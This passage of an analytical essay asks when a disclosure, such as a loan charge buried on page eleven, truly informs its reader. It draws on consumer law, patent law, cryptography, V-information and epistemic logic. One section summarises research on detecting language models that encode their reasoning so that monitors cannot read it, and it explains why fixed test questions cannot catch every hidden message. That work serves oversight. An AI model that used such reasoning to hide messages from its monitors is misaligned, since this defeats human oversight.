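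The EDPB also cautions against assuming that people won't bother to identify someone, because motivation is hard to prove and may change. Disclosure is different, because a determined snoop goes looking for the fact, while a sender who buries a charge on page eleven relies on the borrower not to look. A disclosure standard therefore has to take into account how much effort readers usually make.

#### Telling customers

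Under Article 7(2) of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a trader who gives important information in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner" commits a misleading omission, as if they had left it out. The practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. So if a clear statement of the interest would be unlikely to change that decision, the wording on page eleven doesn't breach this article, however hard it is to read. Article 7(2) treats plain English that a customer can't follow much like a blank page, which is also how the simulation argument led to treating a ciphertext.

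When a trader invites someone to buy, the directive also treats the price as material information. The trader may substitute a method of calculation only if the nature of the product means that nobody could reasonably calculate the price in advance. By that logic, a lender that can work out £1,250 should state that figure rather than tell the borrower how to calculate it. The article makes allowances for media with limited space or time, but it also takes into account what the trader did to provide the information by other means.

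The average consumer is usually defined as someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The CJEU explained this standard in its *Compass Banca* ruling of November 2024. An Italian bank had offered customers a personal loan together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority thought customers would see the two as a single package and fined the bank €4.7 million (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The Italian court hearing the bank's appeal asked the CJEU whether the average consumer should be assumed to have the cognitive biases that psychologists find in real consumers.

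The CJEU ruled that judges may take biases into account, but that the mere risk of a bias doesn't make a practice unfair. Someone has to show that, in the specific situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. Hinrichs and De Hert think this is a high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

The legal blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) describes two other useful parts of the ruling. The average consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not the details of the particular transaction, which the trader must supply. The court also mentioned, when discussing the loan offer, that loan applicants are usually in need, that the contracts were complex and that customers had little time to decide, all of which affect the reader's budget of time and attention. A judge who followed this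 approach with the page-eleven lender would consider the queue at the counter as well as the borrower's understanding of percentages.

The court leaves national judges to decide how a typical consumer would react, using their own judgement rather than a statistical average. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that this is ultimately a question about how much protection consumers ought to have, which data on real behaviour cannot answer. That seems right to me, but data can still show the practical effects of a given answer, such as how many borrowers it leaves uninformed.

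#### Teaching other inventors

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Inventors would often prefer the monopoly without the publishing, so patent law has to deal with their motive to be obscure. The US statute, quoted in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (Wasson, 2024), requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enables "any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. The patent therefore has to make sense to a competent practitioner in the field, but not to anyone else.

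That practitioner may have to experiment. A US appeals court allowed this in *In re Wands* (1988) as long as the experimentation wasn't "undue", and listed eight factors for deciding, including how much experimentation is needed, how much guidance and how many working examples the patent gives, how skilled people in the field are, how predictable the field is, and how broad the patent's claims are.

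In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held Amgen's patent claims to a class of antibodies invalid. The patents gave the amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies that block PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, but they claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on the protein and blocks it. Small changes in an antibody's sequence can have unpredictable effects, so anyone who wanted the others would have had to make candidates and test them. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023) reports that a patent may call for a reasonable amount of experimentation, and that what is reasonable depends on the invention and the field. Lerner David's *Supreme Court Gives “Teeth” To Enablement Requirement* notes that the court reached this result without applying the *Wands* test.

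Fraser quotes the ruling's central principle: "The more one claims, the more one must enable." How much work an inventor can leave to the reader therefore depends partly on what the inventor gets in return. A similar rule for loans would require a lender to state a term more clearly if it earns the lender £1,250 than if it earns £5.

In all three areas, the purpose of the duty determines the reader. Consumer law protects people who buy things, so its reader is a buyer. Patents are supposed to teach other practitioners, so their reader is a practitioner. Privacy law protects against anyone likely to try to extract the information, so its reader is any such person. None of the three sets a budget in minutes or money. The word "reasonable" leaves the budget to whoever decides the case, which keeps the standards flexible but makes it hard for an honest sender to know in advance whether a document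 will pass.

### Concealment expires

Suppose the lender encrypts the interest charge with a 56-bit key, the length that the US government's Data Encryption Standard used from the 1970s. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 thousand trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second needs about 2.3 years to try them all, and one that tries a trillion a second needs about 20 hours. On average, either finds the key in half that time.

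If the borrower has fourteen days to cancel the loan, the slower machine has a less than 2% chance of finding the charge in time, while the faster one is certain to find it on the first day. The lender's message is the same in both cases, so a message that hid the charge when the lender sent it may later stop hiding it, even if nobody has changed it.

Senders can plan for faster computers by using longer keys. Making a search a thousand times faster cancels out about ten bits of key, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, so a sender who uses one can ignore most improvements in hardware. Planning for a better method is much harder, because it can make the search unnecessary.

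AI systems have recently been finding such methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that its researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A subtle speed-up like the one on AES is harder to check.

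The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are more serious, because they concern cryptography that already protects the internet. Anthropic reports that the companies promptly told the US government, which referred to the discoveries when it called on December 2 for a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. In a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

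A day after the announcement, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. Without those details, people speculated online, and some feared for RSA and for banks. Johnson also distinguished this discovery from a paper Anthropic has published on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. The National Security Agency hasn't announced any plan to drop ML-KEM, one of the two.

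A sender who used one of the affected schemes last year now knows that its messages may be easier to decode than it thought, but not which messages or by how much. Switching to a new scheme protects only what the sender encrypts from then on. Anyone who recorded the older messages can keep them in case decoding becomes practical.

The weaknesses have always existed, which creates a problem for formal definitions as well. Hsiao and colleagues' measures count every circuit of the permitted size, including those nobody has thought of. If a small circuit can break one of the affected schemes, then by these measures messages encrypted with that scheme were never hidden, even while nobody could read them. That is the right definition for a cryptographer who wants a guarantee against future discoveries. But when we judge whether a disclosure informed anyone, the reader class should contain only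 the methods the reader could have used at the time.

### The date of disclosure or the date of use

If the cost of extracting information changes over time, any budget must specify the date it applies to. The two obvious choices are the day the sender sent the message and the day the reader needed the fact.

We should judge whether the reader was left ignorant as of the date of use. A borrower needs to know the interest before the right to cancel runs out, and an easier way of decoding the contract is no use to them after that. Suppose a borrower signed the page-eleven terms in 2020 and finished paying in 2022. In 2026 they could photograph the contract and learn the interest in a minute, but the charge was still hidden from them when it mattered. If we judged by a later date, a sender could excuse almost anything by predicting that computers will improve.

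The information can also become harder to extract between the two dates. The terms might set the interest by reference to a table on the lender's website, and the lender might later take the table down. A borrower could have found the rate on the first day but not when checking a payment a year later.

Blame is a different matter, because senders can act only on what they know. A sender who chose a sound cipher in 2024 to protect customers' records did nothing wrong, even if the cipher turns out to be weak. But senders should also allow for changes they can foresee. Recital 26 includes technological developments as well as current technology, and a sender who chose a 56-bit key for records that had to stay secret for decades couldn't claim to be surprised when the key became too weak.

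A sender can also become responsible later. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if the chance of identifying people in an anonymous dataset is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and the controller is accountable for what it does with them from then on. The EDPB recommends checking periodically. The same approach would suit a disclosure that stays in use for years, such as terms that a lender keeps giving to new customers. If the lender learns in the second year that most borrowers think the loan costs £2,400, it can't defend the third year's contracts by saying it didn't know when it wrote the first.

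## Measuring how much of a disclosure the reader can use

After choosing a reader and a budget, we still need to measure how much of the fact that reader gets, because a hurried borrower may get only part of it. Xu and colleagues provide a measure called *predictive V-information*, where V is the class of readers.

### Scoring a forecast

V-information models the reader as a forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible answer and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true one. The penalty is 1 bit if they gave the truth a 50% chance, 2 bits if they gave it 25%, and zero if they were certain of it. If they ruled out the truth, the penalty is infinite, which discourages them from overstating their confidence.

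The reader class V is a set of methods for turning a message into a forecast. (The technical name is *predictive family*.) Each method f accepts either a message x or a blank, ∅, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the answer y after reading x. Xu and colleagues define two entropies:

H_V(Y|∅) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here E is the average over all the messages that the sender might send, and inf is the lowest average penalty that methods in the class can reach. So H_V(Y|∅) is the best that the class can do without the message, and H_V(Y|X) is the best it can do with it. V-information is the difference:

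I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The class must satisfy one condition, *optional ignorance*. If any method in the class ever forecasts, for example, "70% yes", the class must also contain a method that forecasts "70% yes" whatever the message is, even if it is blank. A reader can then always ignore the message, so V-information is never negative, and a message unrelated to the fact scores zero.

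Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, write that human learners easily meet this condition. That seems too optimistic about people in a hurry. A borrower who has just seen "24%" in large type may be unable to ignore it, even if they would forecast better without it. The message would then make their forecast worse, but its V-information would be zero.

If V contains every possible method, however slow, the two entropies are Shannon entropies and V-information is mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed margin of error, V-information is a multiple of R², the share of variation that a line accounts for.

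### Processing can add usable information

Shannon's theory includes a rule called the data processing inequality. For any function t, the processed message t(X) has no more mutual information with Y than X had:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

By this measure, a lender who turns the page-eleven terms into a plain sentence has added nothing.

V-information behaves differently, as Xu and colleagues' RSA example shows. Let X be an encrypted text, t the decryption, and Y some label that one might want to predict from the text, such as its topic. As before, the encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with Y. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing methods, then

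I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption has created usable information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains that the function has done useful work for whoever reads its output. If every method in V could decrypt the text before making its forecast, V could do at least as well with the encrypted text as with the decrypted text, and the data processing inequality would hold again.

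For the loan, t is the sum of the twenty-four interest payments. Computing this sum in advance adds a lot of usable information for readers who have two minutes, and none for accountants who have an afternoon. The increase in usable information therefore measures how much a presentation helps a particular class of readers.

Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. A reader who knows two secret primes can easily compute their product, but the product is little help to a reader with realistic computing power who wants to find the primes.

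### One bit and three budgets

Suppose that half of a lender's loans cost more than £1,000 in interest, and the target fact is whether a given loan does. A borrower who hasn't seen the contract can do no better than "50% yes", which has a penalty of 1 bit. A perfect reader could work out the answer from the contract and would have no penalty, so the contract contains 1 bit of information about the target fact.

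Now suppose that the best method available to a borrower with one minute gets the answer right on 60% of contracts. The method should give its answer a probability of 60%, and it pays 0.74 bits when right and 1.32 bits when wrong. The average is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits. That is only 0.03 bits better than not reading the contract. The same calculation for longer budgets gives the following:

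| Time with the contract | Answers right | Usable information | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Ten minutes | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One hour | 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits |

These figures assume the method is equally reliable on every contract. If the ten-minute borrower is instead certain about half of the contracts and has no idea about the rest, they still get 75% right. Their average penalty is half a bit, so they have 0.5 bits of usable information instead of 0.19. They know which contracts they have understood, so they know when to ask for help.

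A table like this shows the extraction cost, which is the smallest budget that gives the reader enough usable information to count as getting the fact. If we set that threshold at 0.7 bits, the extraction cost for this contract is about an hour.

In practice, V-information has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody has the full range of contracts and answers. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error is no more than the sum of two terms. Their proof assumes that the penalty for any forecast by a method in the class stays below a fixed limit. The first term grows with the flexibility of the class, measured by how well its methods can fit pure noise. The second depends on the largest possible penalty and the confidence required. Both typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as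 many contracts.

The guarantee is weak for small samples. If no method gives an answer less than a 1% chance, the largest penalty is 6.6 bits. With 10,000 contracts and 95% confidence, the term for the largest penalty alone is about 0.36 bits, over a third of the bit at stake. Reducing it to 0.036 bits takes a million contracts. Actual errors may be much smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

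In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) estimate usable information by training two copies of a language model, one on the messages and the other on an empty string in place of each message. The estimate is the difference between their average penalties on fresh examples. This estimate can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. For that reason, in *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

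### The best method and the actual reader

V-information measures how well the best method in a class performs, but a real reader may use a worse one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have one full bit of V-information about a yes-or-no fact, relative to the same class, although one system is never wrong and the other is wrong half the time.

The ten-minute borrower could fail in the same way if they were right 75% of the time but always felt 95% sure. Their average penalty would be 1.14 bits, higher than the 1 bit they would have had without opening the contract. The usable information would still be 0.19 bits, because someone who used the same method but judged its reliability correctly would have gained that much.

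The borrower who multiplies 1% by twenty-four months is a more awkward case. On any two-year loan with these terms, that calculation gives exactly 48/25 of the true interest, so a method that then multiplies the result by 25/48 is always right. Here it turns £2,400 into £1,250. If the class contains that method, the contract has full usable information, even if every borrower who signs it believes that the loan costs £2,400. The lender who always quotes half the true charge raises the same problem. Anyone who uses V-information to judge a disclosure should therefore restrict the class to methods that people actually use, or report the real readers' penalties alongside the V-information.

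*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), which is about communication between AI systems, distinguishes three reasons a prediction can go wrong. The message may lack the information, the reader class may be unable to use the information it contains, or the particular reader may do worse than the class allows. The paper's respective remedies are a more informative message or link, a more capable class of readers, and better training and calibration. In the overconfident borrower's case, the contract determines the answer, so none of the 1.14 bits is due to missing information. The limits of ten-minute reading account for 0.81 bits, and the borrower's overconfidence for the other 0.33.

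The paper also gives a simple formula for readers who see only part of a message. If they see the part U and can use it perfectly, the class loses exactly I(Y;X|U), the information that the rest of the message would have added. For someone who stops after page ten, the loss is the information page eleven adds about the interest.

### Why a stronger reader may gain less

Adding methods to a class can never make its best forecast worse, so both entropies fall or stay the same as the class grows. V-information, the difference between them, can rise or fall.

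Suppose that 90% of the lender's loans cost more than £1,000, and a newcomer and a broker must predict whether this one does. The newcomer can answer only "certainly yes", "certainly no" or "50–50". The broker can also answer "90% yes", because they know the market. Without the contract, the newcomer has to choose "50–50", since the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, and their average penalty is 1 bit. The broker's is 0.47 bits. If the contract then states the interest in a plain sentence, both can answer with certainty and have no penalty. The newcomer gains 1 bit and the broker only 0.47, although the broker can use every method the newcomer can.

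According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the task is at least as easy for the larger class if both classes can represent how common each answer is.

Readers also bring other documents with them. Hewitt and colleagues define a conditional version for this, where B is what the reader already has:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

If B is an advert that gives the monthly rate, the amount and the repayment schedule, an accountant can work out the interest before seeing the contract. A plain sentence in the contract stating the interest then informs a borrower who couldn't use the advert, but adds nothing for the accountant. This is because the accountant already knew the interest, not because the sentence was harder for them to read.

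This affects how to define the gap between a limited reader and a perfect one. One could compare the improvements:

I(X;Y) − I_V(X → Y)

Or one could compare the uncertainty that remains after reading:

H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)

The two comparisons differ by how much worse the class was than a perfect forecaster before it saw the message. For the newcomer, the comparison of improvements gives 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits, as if they had extracted more than the contract contained. The comparison of remaining uncertainty correctly gives zero, because the newcomer ends up knowing everything the contract contains about the matter. This second comparison can never be negative, and its value can only shrink as the class grows. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, use the same kind of excess to explain why compressing a language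 model's internal states often takes orders of magnitude more bits than their entropy.

Remaining uncertainty is the better measure of concealment, because the complaint is about what the reader still doesn't know. The choice makes no difference in the example with even odds, since every reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

### A decryptor with the key written in

V-information measures what the best method in the reader class can extract, even if nobody could find that method. Setting the class to "all small, fast programs" avoids arguing about what borrowers can do, but it can overstate how much of a disclosure they can use.

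Suppose the lender encrypts every contract with the same RSA key. A small, fast program containing the key's two secret primes, about 250 bytes in total, can decrypt any of them. Nobody outside the lender can write this program, but it exists, so it belongs to the class of all small, fast programs. For that class, H_V(Y|X) is therefore zero, and the encrypted contracts have full usable information. Averaging over many contracts doesn't change this, because the same program decrypts them all.

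Cryptographers have the same trouble with hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short fingerprint. People rely on nobody being able to produce two texts with the same fingerprint. But there are more texts than fingerprints, so such pairs exist, and so does a short program that prints one. Rogaway (2007) observes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that humans may just be unable to write that program down. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling one widely used function secure means that, so far as we know, no human knows such a program.

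The problem also arises in real cryptographic schemes. Researchers commonly define a scheme's security level by saying that no attack below a certain running time has a high chance of success. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, give strong evidence that faster attacks exist against several standard schemes, including AES-128 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Those attacks depend on preparatory computation that the definition doesn't count.

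One repair is to average over all the keys the lender might have drawn. A program with one key built in is then useless for almost every message, and a small program can't hold many keys. Semantic security works this way, and so do most formal treatments of hash functions.

The other repair is to count the difficulty of finding the method. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes *surplus description length*. A learner forecasts the answer for one message, receives a penalty, sees the true answer, adjusts its method and goes on to the next message. Surplus description length is the total by which the learner's penalties exceed a chosen target.

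Suppose the target is a loss of 0.3 bits per contract. If a learner has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first twenty page-eleven contracts, then works out the method and meets the target, its surplus is 20 × 0.7, or 14 bits. With encrypted contracts, a decryptor exists but the learner never finds it, so its loss stays at about 1 bit per contract and the surplus grows without limit.

The measure has practical drawbacks, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). It assumes an effectively unlimited supply of examples, and its basic form also requires knowing the best penalty that the class can achieve. The paper replaces that best penalty with the one the trained model reaches on test data, which anyone can compute for a dataset of any size.

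Neither repair quite fits a borrower, who has one contract and no correct answers to learn from. Limiting the class to methods that were available at the time also excludes the decryptor, just as it excluded attacks that rely on undiscovered weaknesses in ciphers.

### Scoring a single message

V-information is an average, but a borrower signs one contract. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a *pointwise* version that scores a single message x with a true answer y:

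PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the method that does best on average without the message, and g′ is the method that does best on average with it. The score measures, in bits, how much more probable the message made the true answer. Averaging this score over all messages gives V-information.

The one-hour borrower is right 95% of the time. When they read a contract correctly, the probability they assign to the truth rises from 50% to 95%, and the score is 0.93 bits. When they misread one, it falls from 50% to 5%, and the score is −3.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.93 − 0.05 × 3.32, or 0.71 bits, as in the table. A lender with 50,000 such borrowers could truthfully report 0.71 bits of usable information while 2,500 of them were confidently wrong.

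A negative score can have an innocent cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues scored sentences that linguists had labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The lowest score, about −4.6 bits, went to "Wash you!", which was labelled ungrammatical. Other sentences near the bottom turned out to be mislabelled. For a contract, a very low score is a reason to check whether the message is true and the recorded answer is right before blaming the wording.

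The score also depends on the pool of messages, because g and g′ are the best methods for the whole pool. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" would score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even though the sentiment is the same. A lender could exploit this by adding thousands of simple loans to the pool, which would raise the average without any change to its difficult contracts. Averaging the pointwise scores over the difficult contracts alone would reveal this. Strictly, that average isn't their V-information, because readers who specialised in those contracts might find a better method.

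One can also find which part of a message the usable information comes from. Zhang and colleagues did this with tweets labelled by people as hate speech, offensive or neither. For a small language model, the full tweets had 0.65 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone had 0.56. With a loan contract, one could blank out everything except the summary box and measure how much usable information remained. If nearly all of it did, the other pages might add little that the reader can use.

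### What one reader gets and another doesn't

Xu and colleagues also tested methods meant to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data about people. These methods train a model to transform the data until an opposing model can no longer predict the attribute. On three datasets, they worked well against the type of opposing model used in training, but other types could still extract the attribute.

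The difference between readers can also grow without anyone hiding anything. Frey and Ethayarajh found that after ChatGPT's release, Etsy product listings contained 0.14 bits more usable information for predicting whether an AI agent would select the product, over 40% of the largest possible increase. People who read the same listings showed little or no change in what they could use.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define a measure of such differences in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They want to catch language models that write out their reasoning in a form that the models can use but their monitors can't. Their measure compares how well different readers perform after reading a text. The usual tests for steganography compare a suspicious text with known innocent ones, and nobody has a reliable collection of innocent model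 reasoning.

Probabilities from different language models are hard to compare, so they first replace the penalty with a *utility* u(y, c), the value of giving the response c when the truth is y. It could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the pounds that a borrower saves. A decoder d is a method that produces a response, and the class V now contains decoders. If B again stands for what the reader already has, the best achievable utilities are:

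U_V(Y|B) = sup_{d∈V} E[u(Y, d[B])]

U_V(Y|B, X) = sup_{d∈V} E[u(Y, d[B, X])]

where sup is the highest average that the class can reach. *Generalised V-information* is the gain from having the message:

I^u_V(X → Y | B) = U_V(Y|B, X) − U_V(Y|B)

If the response is a forecast and the utility is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth, this is ordinary V-information, with B as background.

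The *steganographic gap* compares two readers. The insider, which Anwar and colleagues call the Receiver, may know how to decode the message. The outsider, which they call the Sentinel, should be about as capable but doesn't know the code. The gap is the insider's gain minus the outsider's:

Δ(X) = I_in(X → Y) − I_out(X → Y)

Its units are those of the utility, so there is also a normalised version:

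Δ̃(X) = Δ(X) / I_in(X → Y) = 1 − I_out(X → Y) / I_in(X → Y)

When the insider gains something and the gap isn't negative, this measure is the share of the insider's gain that the outsider misses. A value of 1 means the outsider gains nothing.

Suppose a broker who knows the lender's contracts answers the £1,000 question correctly 95% of the time, and a borrower with one minute does so 60% of the time. Each would be right half the time without the contract. The contract raises the broker's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the borrower's by 10, so the gap is 35 points, or 0.78 when normalised. Measured in bits, the gap is 0.68, or 0.96 when normalised. The choice of utility has a large effect on how much the contract seems to hide, so whoever chooses it should say why. Accuracy also doesn't measure information that leaves the reader's answer unchanged. If 90% of loans cost more than £1,000,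 a borrower who becomes 97% sure of a "yes" would have answered "yes" anyway.

The gap can be negative. If the contract raises the broker's accuracy from 90% to 95% and the borrower's by 10 points, the gap is −5 points, even though the broker still knows far more than the borrower. Anwar and colleagues found a negative gap when they used a weaker model as the outsider.

A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues show this with a message that is just the fact, 0 or 1, plus random noise from a standard bell curve. An insider who answers "1" whenever the message is above one half is right 69% of the time, while an outsider who can only answer "1" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points even though the message contains no code. They recommend trying several outsiders of increasing ability, since a gap that persists against very capable ones is better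 evidence of a private code.

An accountant with no inside knowledge can close the gap between what the borrower and the broker understand, so page eleven doesn't contain a secret code. But the borrower's difficulty is with arithmetic on public information, and a loan whose terms can't be simplified could produce the same gap. Measuring the gap therefore can't distinguish obfuscation from unavoidable complexity.

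### The choice of question

All of these measures depend on the question the reader is trying to answer. Almost anyone can use page eleven to work out the first monthly payment, which is £100 interest plus a twenty-fourth of £10,000, or £516.67. The contract therefore has plenty of usable information for a borrower who asks whether they can afford that payment, but it may have hardly any for one who asks what the loan costs altogether. A lender could get a good score by testing its customers only on the first payment.

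Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of questions can catch everything a sender hides. Given any list, a sender can toss a coin unrelated to the answers, encrypt the result with a key that only the insider has, and add it to an ordinary message. If both readers can use the ordinary part equally well, the gap between them is zero for every question on the list. But the insider always knows how the coin landed, while the outsider has to guess, so the gap on that question is 50 percentage points. Adding questions to the list can reduce what a sender is able to hide, but can't eliminate it.

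A fact can also escape notice because the reader lacks a second document. Suppose Y is the answer to the £1,000 question, written as 0 or 1, and W is a random bit that the lender will publish next month. The lender works out whether Y and W are the same and encrypts only that result for the insider. Until W appears, even the insider learns nothing about Y, so a test done today finds no gap between the insider and the outsider. Next month the insider can work out Y exactly, and the outsider still can't. Testers should therefore give readers everything they will have when they act on the message.

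Some measures don't require choosing a task. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces one, *epiplexity*, which counts the structure that a limited observer can extract from data whatever the task. Choosing a task is easier when judging a disclosure than when searching for unknown secrets, because the complaint identifies the fact at issue. If the lender had a duty to tell the borrower the total interest, the test is whether the borrower can work out the total interest, and a good score on the first payment is no defence.

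## Published premises and unstated conclusions

The page-eleven terms never state the interest, but the interest follows from them. Whether a sender who supplies the premises has disclosed the conclusion depends on how hard the conclusion is to reach. Suppose a sender publishes the number 8051, and the target fact is its two prime factors. One of them must be smaller than the square root of 8051, which is just under 90, and only 24 primes are that small. A reader who tries them in order finds on the twenty-third attempt that 8051 is 83 times 97. If the sender instead publishes N, the product of two 300-digit primes, the factors follow from the number in the same way, but no reader is likely to find them.

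Factoring even 8051 takes some work. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls meeting this problem in a school maths contest with a five-minute limit. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick is that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Larger numbers have become easier to factor. In 1970, people could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers, and by 1990 the record was 116 digits. A 129-digit number that a *Scientific American* column had expected to stay safe for 40 quadrillion years was factored in 1994.

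### Knowing everything that follows

The standard formal account of knowledge can't tell 8051 and N apart. It goes back to the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, who published it in 1962. Someone knows a fact if it is true in every "possible world", meaning every way things could be that they haven't ruled out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the axiom that causes the trouble, where Kφ means "the reader knows φ":

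(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

In the standard account of knowledge, anyone who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. People in this account know all logical truths and every consequence of what they know, which is called *logical omniscience*. The product of 83 and 97 is 8051 in every possible world, so the reader knew the factors of 8051 before anyone published the number, and the same is true of N. The interest is £1,250 in every world where the page-eleven terms hold, so a borrower who has read the terms knows the interest, and so does one who has only the encrypted sentence and the public key.

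Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls for an account of knowledge that allows for "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs". Simply listing the sentences that a person knows would avoid assuming that they know everything those sentences imply, but a list can't explain how or why they know them. It could also leave out obvious conclusions. A borrower who knows that they are borrowing £10,000 at a cost of £1,250 should count as knowing that they will repay £11,250.

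That sum takes one easy step, but a long calculation is also made up of easy steps. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical Omniscience As Infeasibility*, conclude that no qualitative rule will solve the problem. If we assume that a reader can take any simple step, we must also assume that they can take a million of them, so an account of real readers has to count the steps.

### What a deduction adds

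If the premises already contain the conclusion, it is hard to say what anyone gains by drawing it. Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) reviews several attempts to explain it. Carl Hempel held that a theorem may be psychologically new to us but contains nothing beyond its premises. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see what follows from what just by looking. A truth table is one such notation, with one row for each combination of true and false. But the table for a contract with thirty yes-or-no conditions has about a billion rows, so nobody could read it.

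Hintikka's own answer was to distinguish depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. In this scheme, arguments that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if" still add no information, because a mechanical procedure can check them. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the procedure is probably infeasible for long arguments. They instead distinguish information the reader holds from *virtual information*, which the reader must suppose for the sake of argument.

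For example, suppose page three of a contract imposes a £50 fee on borrowers who repay early, and page nine imposes a £50 fee on borrowers who don't. Every borrower pays the fee. To work this out, a borrower has to make two assumptions that aren't in the contract, first that they will repay early and then that they won't, and find that the fee applies in both cases.

The *depth* of an inference is the number of suppositions that the reader must nest inside one another. At depth 0, as *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) explains, the reader can use only information they actually hold as premises. Inferring the fee requires depth 1. At any fixed depth, a computer can check what follows in polynomial time, but the time required grows with the depth. With unlimited depth, the reader can again draw every conclusion that follows from the premises.

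A sender who publishes premises has therefore disclosed the depth-0 conclusions to everyone, and deeper ones only to readers who can nest that many suppositions. This standard suits contracts that are difficult because of exceptions to exceptions. It also distinguishes 8051 from N if we write the arithmetic as a network of logic gates. To work backwards from the product, a reader has to suppose values for the binary digits of a factor, and 83 has seven of those while a 300-digit prime has about a thousand. However, working forwards from the page-eleven terms takes no suppositions, so the £1,250 is at depth 0. By this standard, the lender has disclosed it as fully as if the contract stated it, even though the arithmetic takes half an hour.

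### Conclusions a reader can compute

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi took a more direct approach in 1994 by including the reader's method in the definition of knowledge. In their theory of *algorithmic knowledge*, each reader has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any statement, and the reader knows the statements that get a "Yes". *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* applies the theory to attackers with limited computing power and takes "?" to mean that the algorithm lacks the resources to compute the answer.

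Given page eleven and the statement "the interest is £1,250", an accountant's algorithm returns "Yes", and a careful borrower's algorithm, limited to two minutes, returns "?". This agrees with the working definition. A borrower who multiplies 1% by twenty-four gets "No" for £1,250 and "Yes" for £2,400. Halpern and Pucella would call that algorithm unsound, and unless we require soundness, the borrower "knows" something false. The logic treats "No" and "?" alike, as a lack of knowledge, as *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out, but only a "?" gives the borrower a reason to ask for help.

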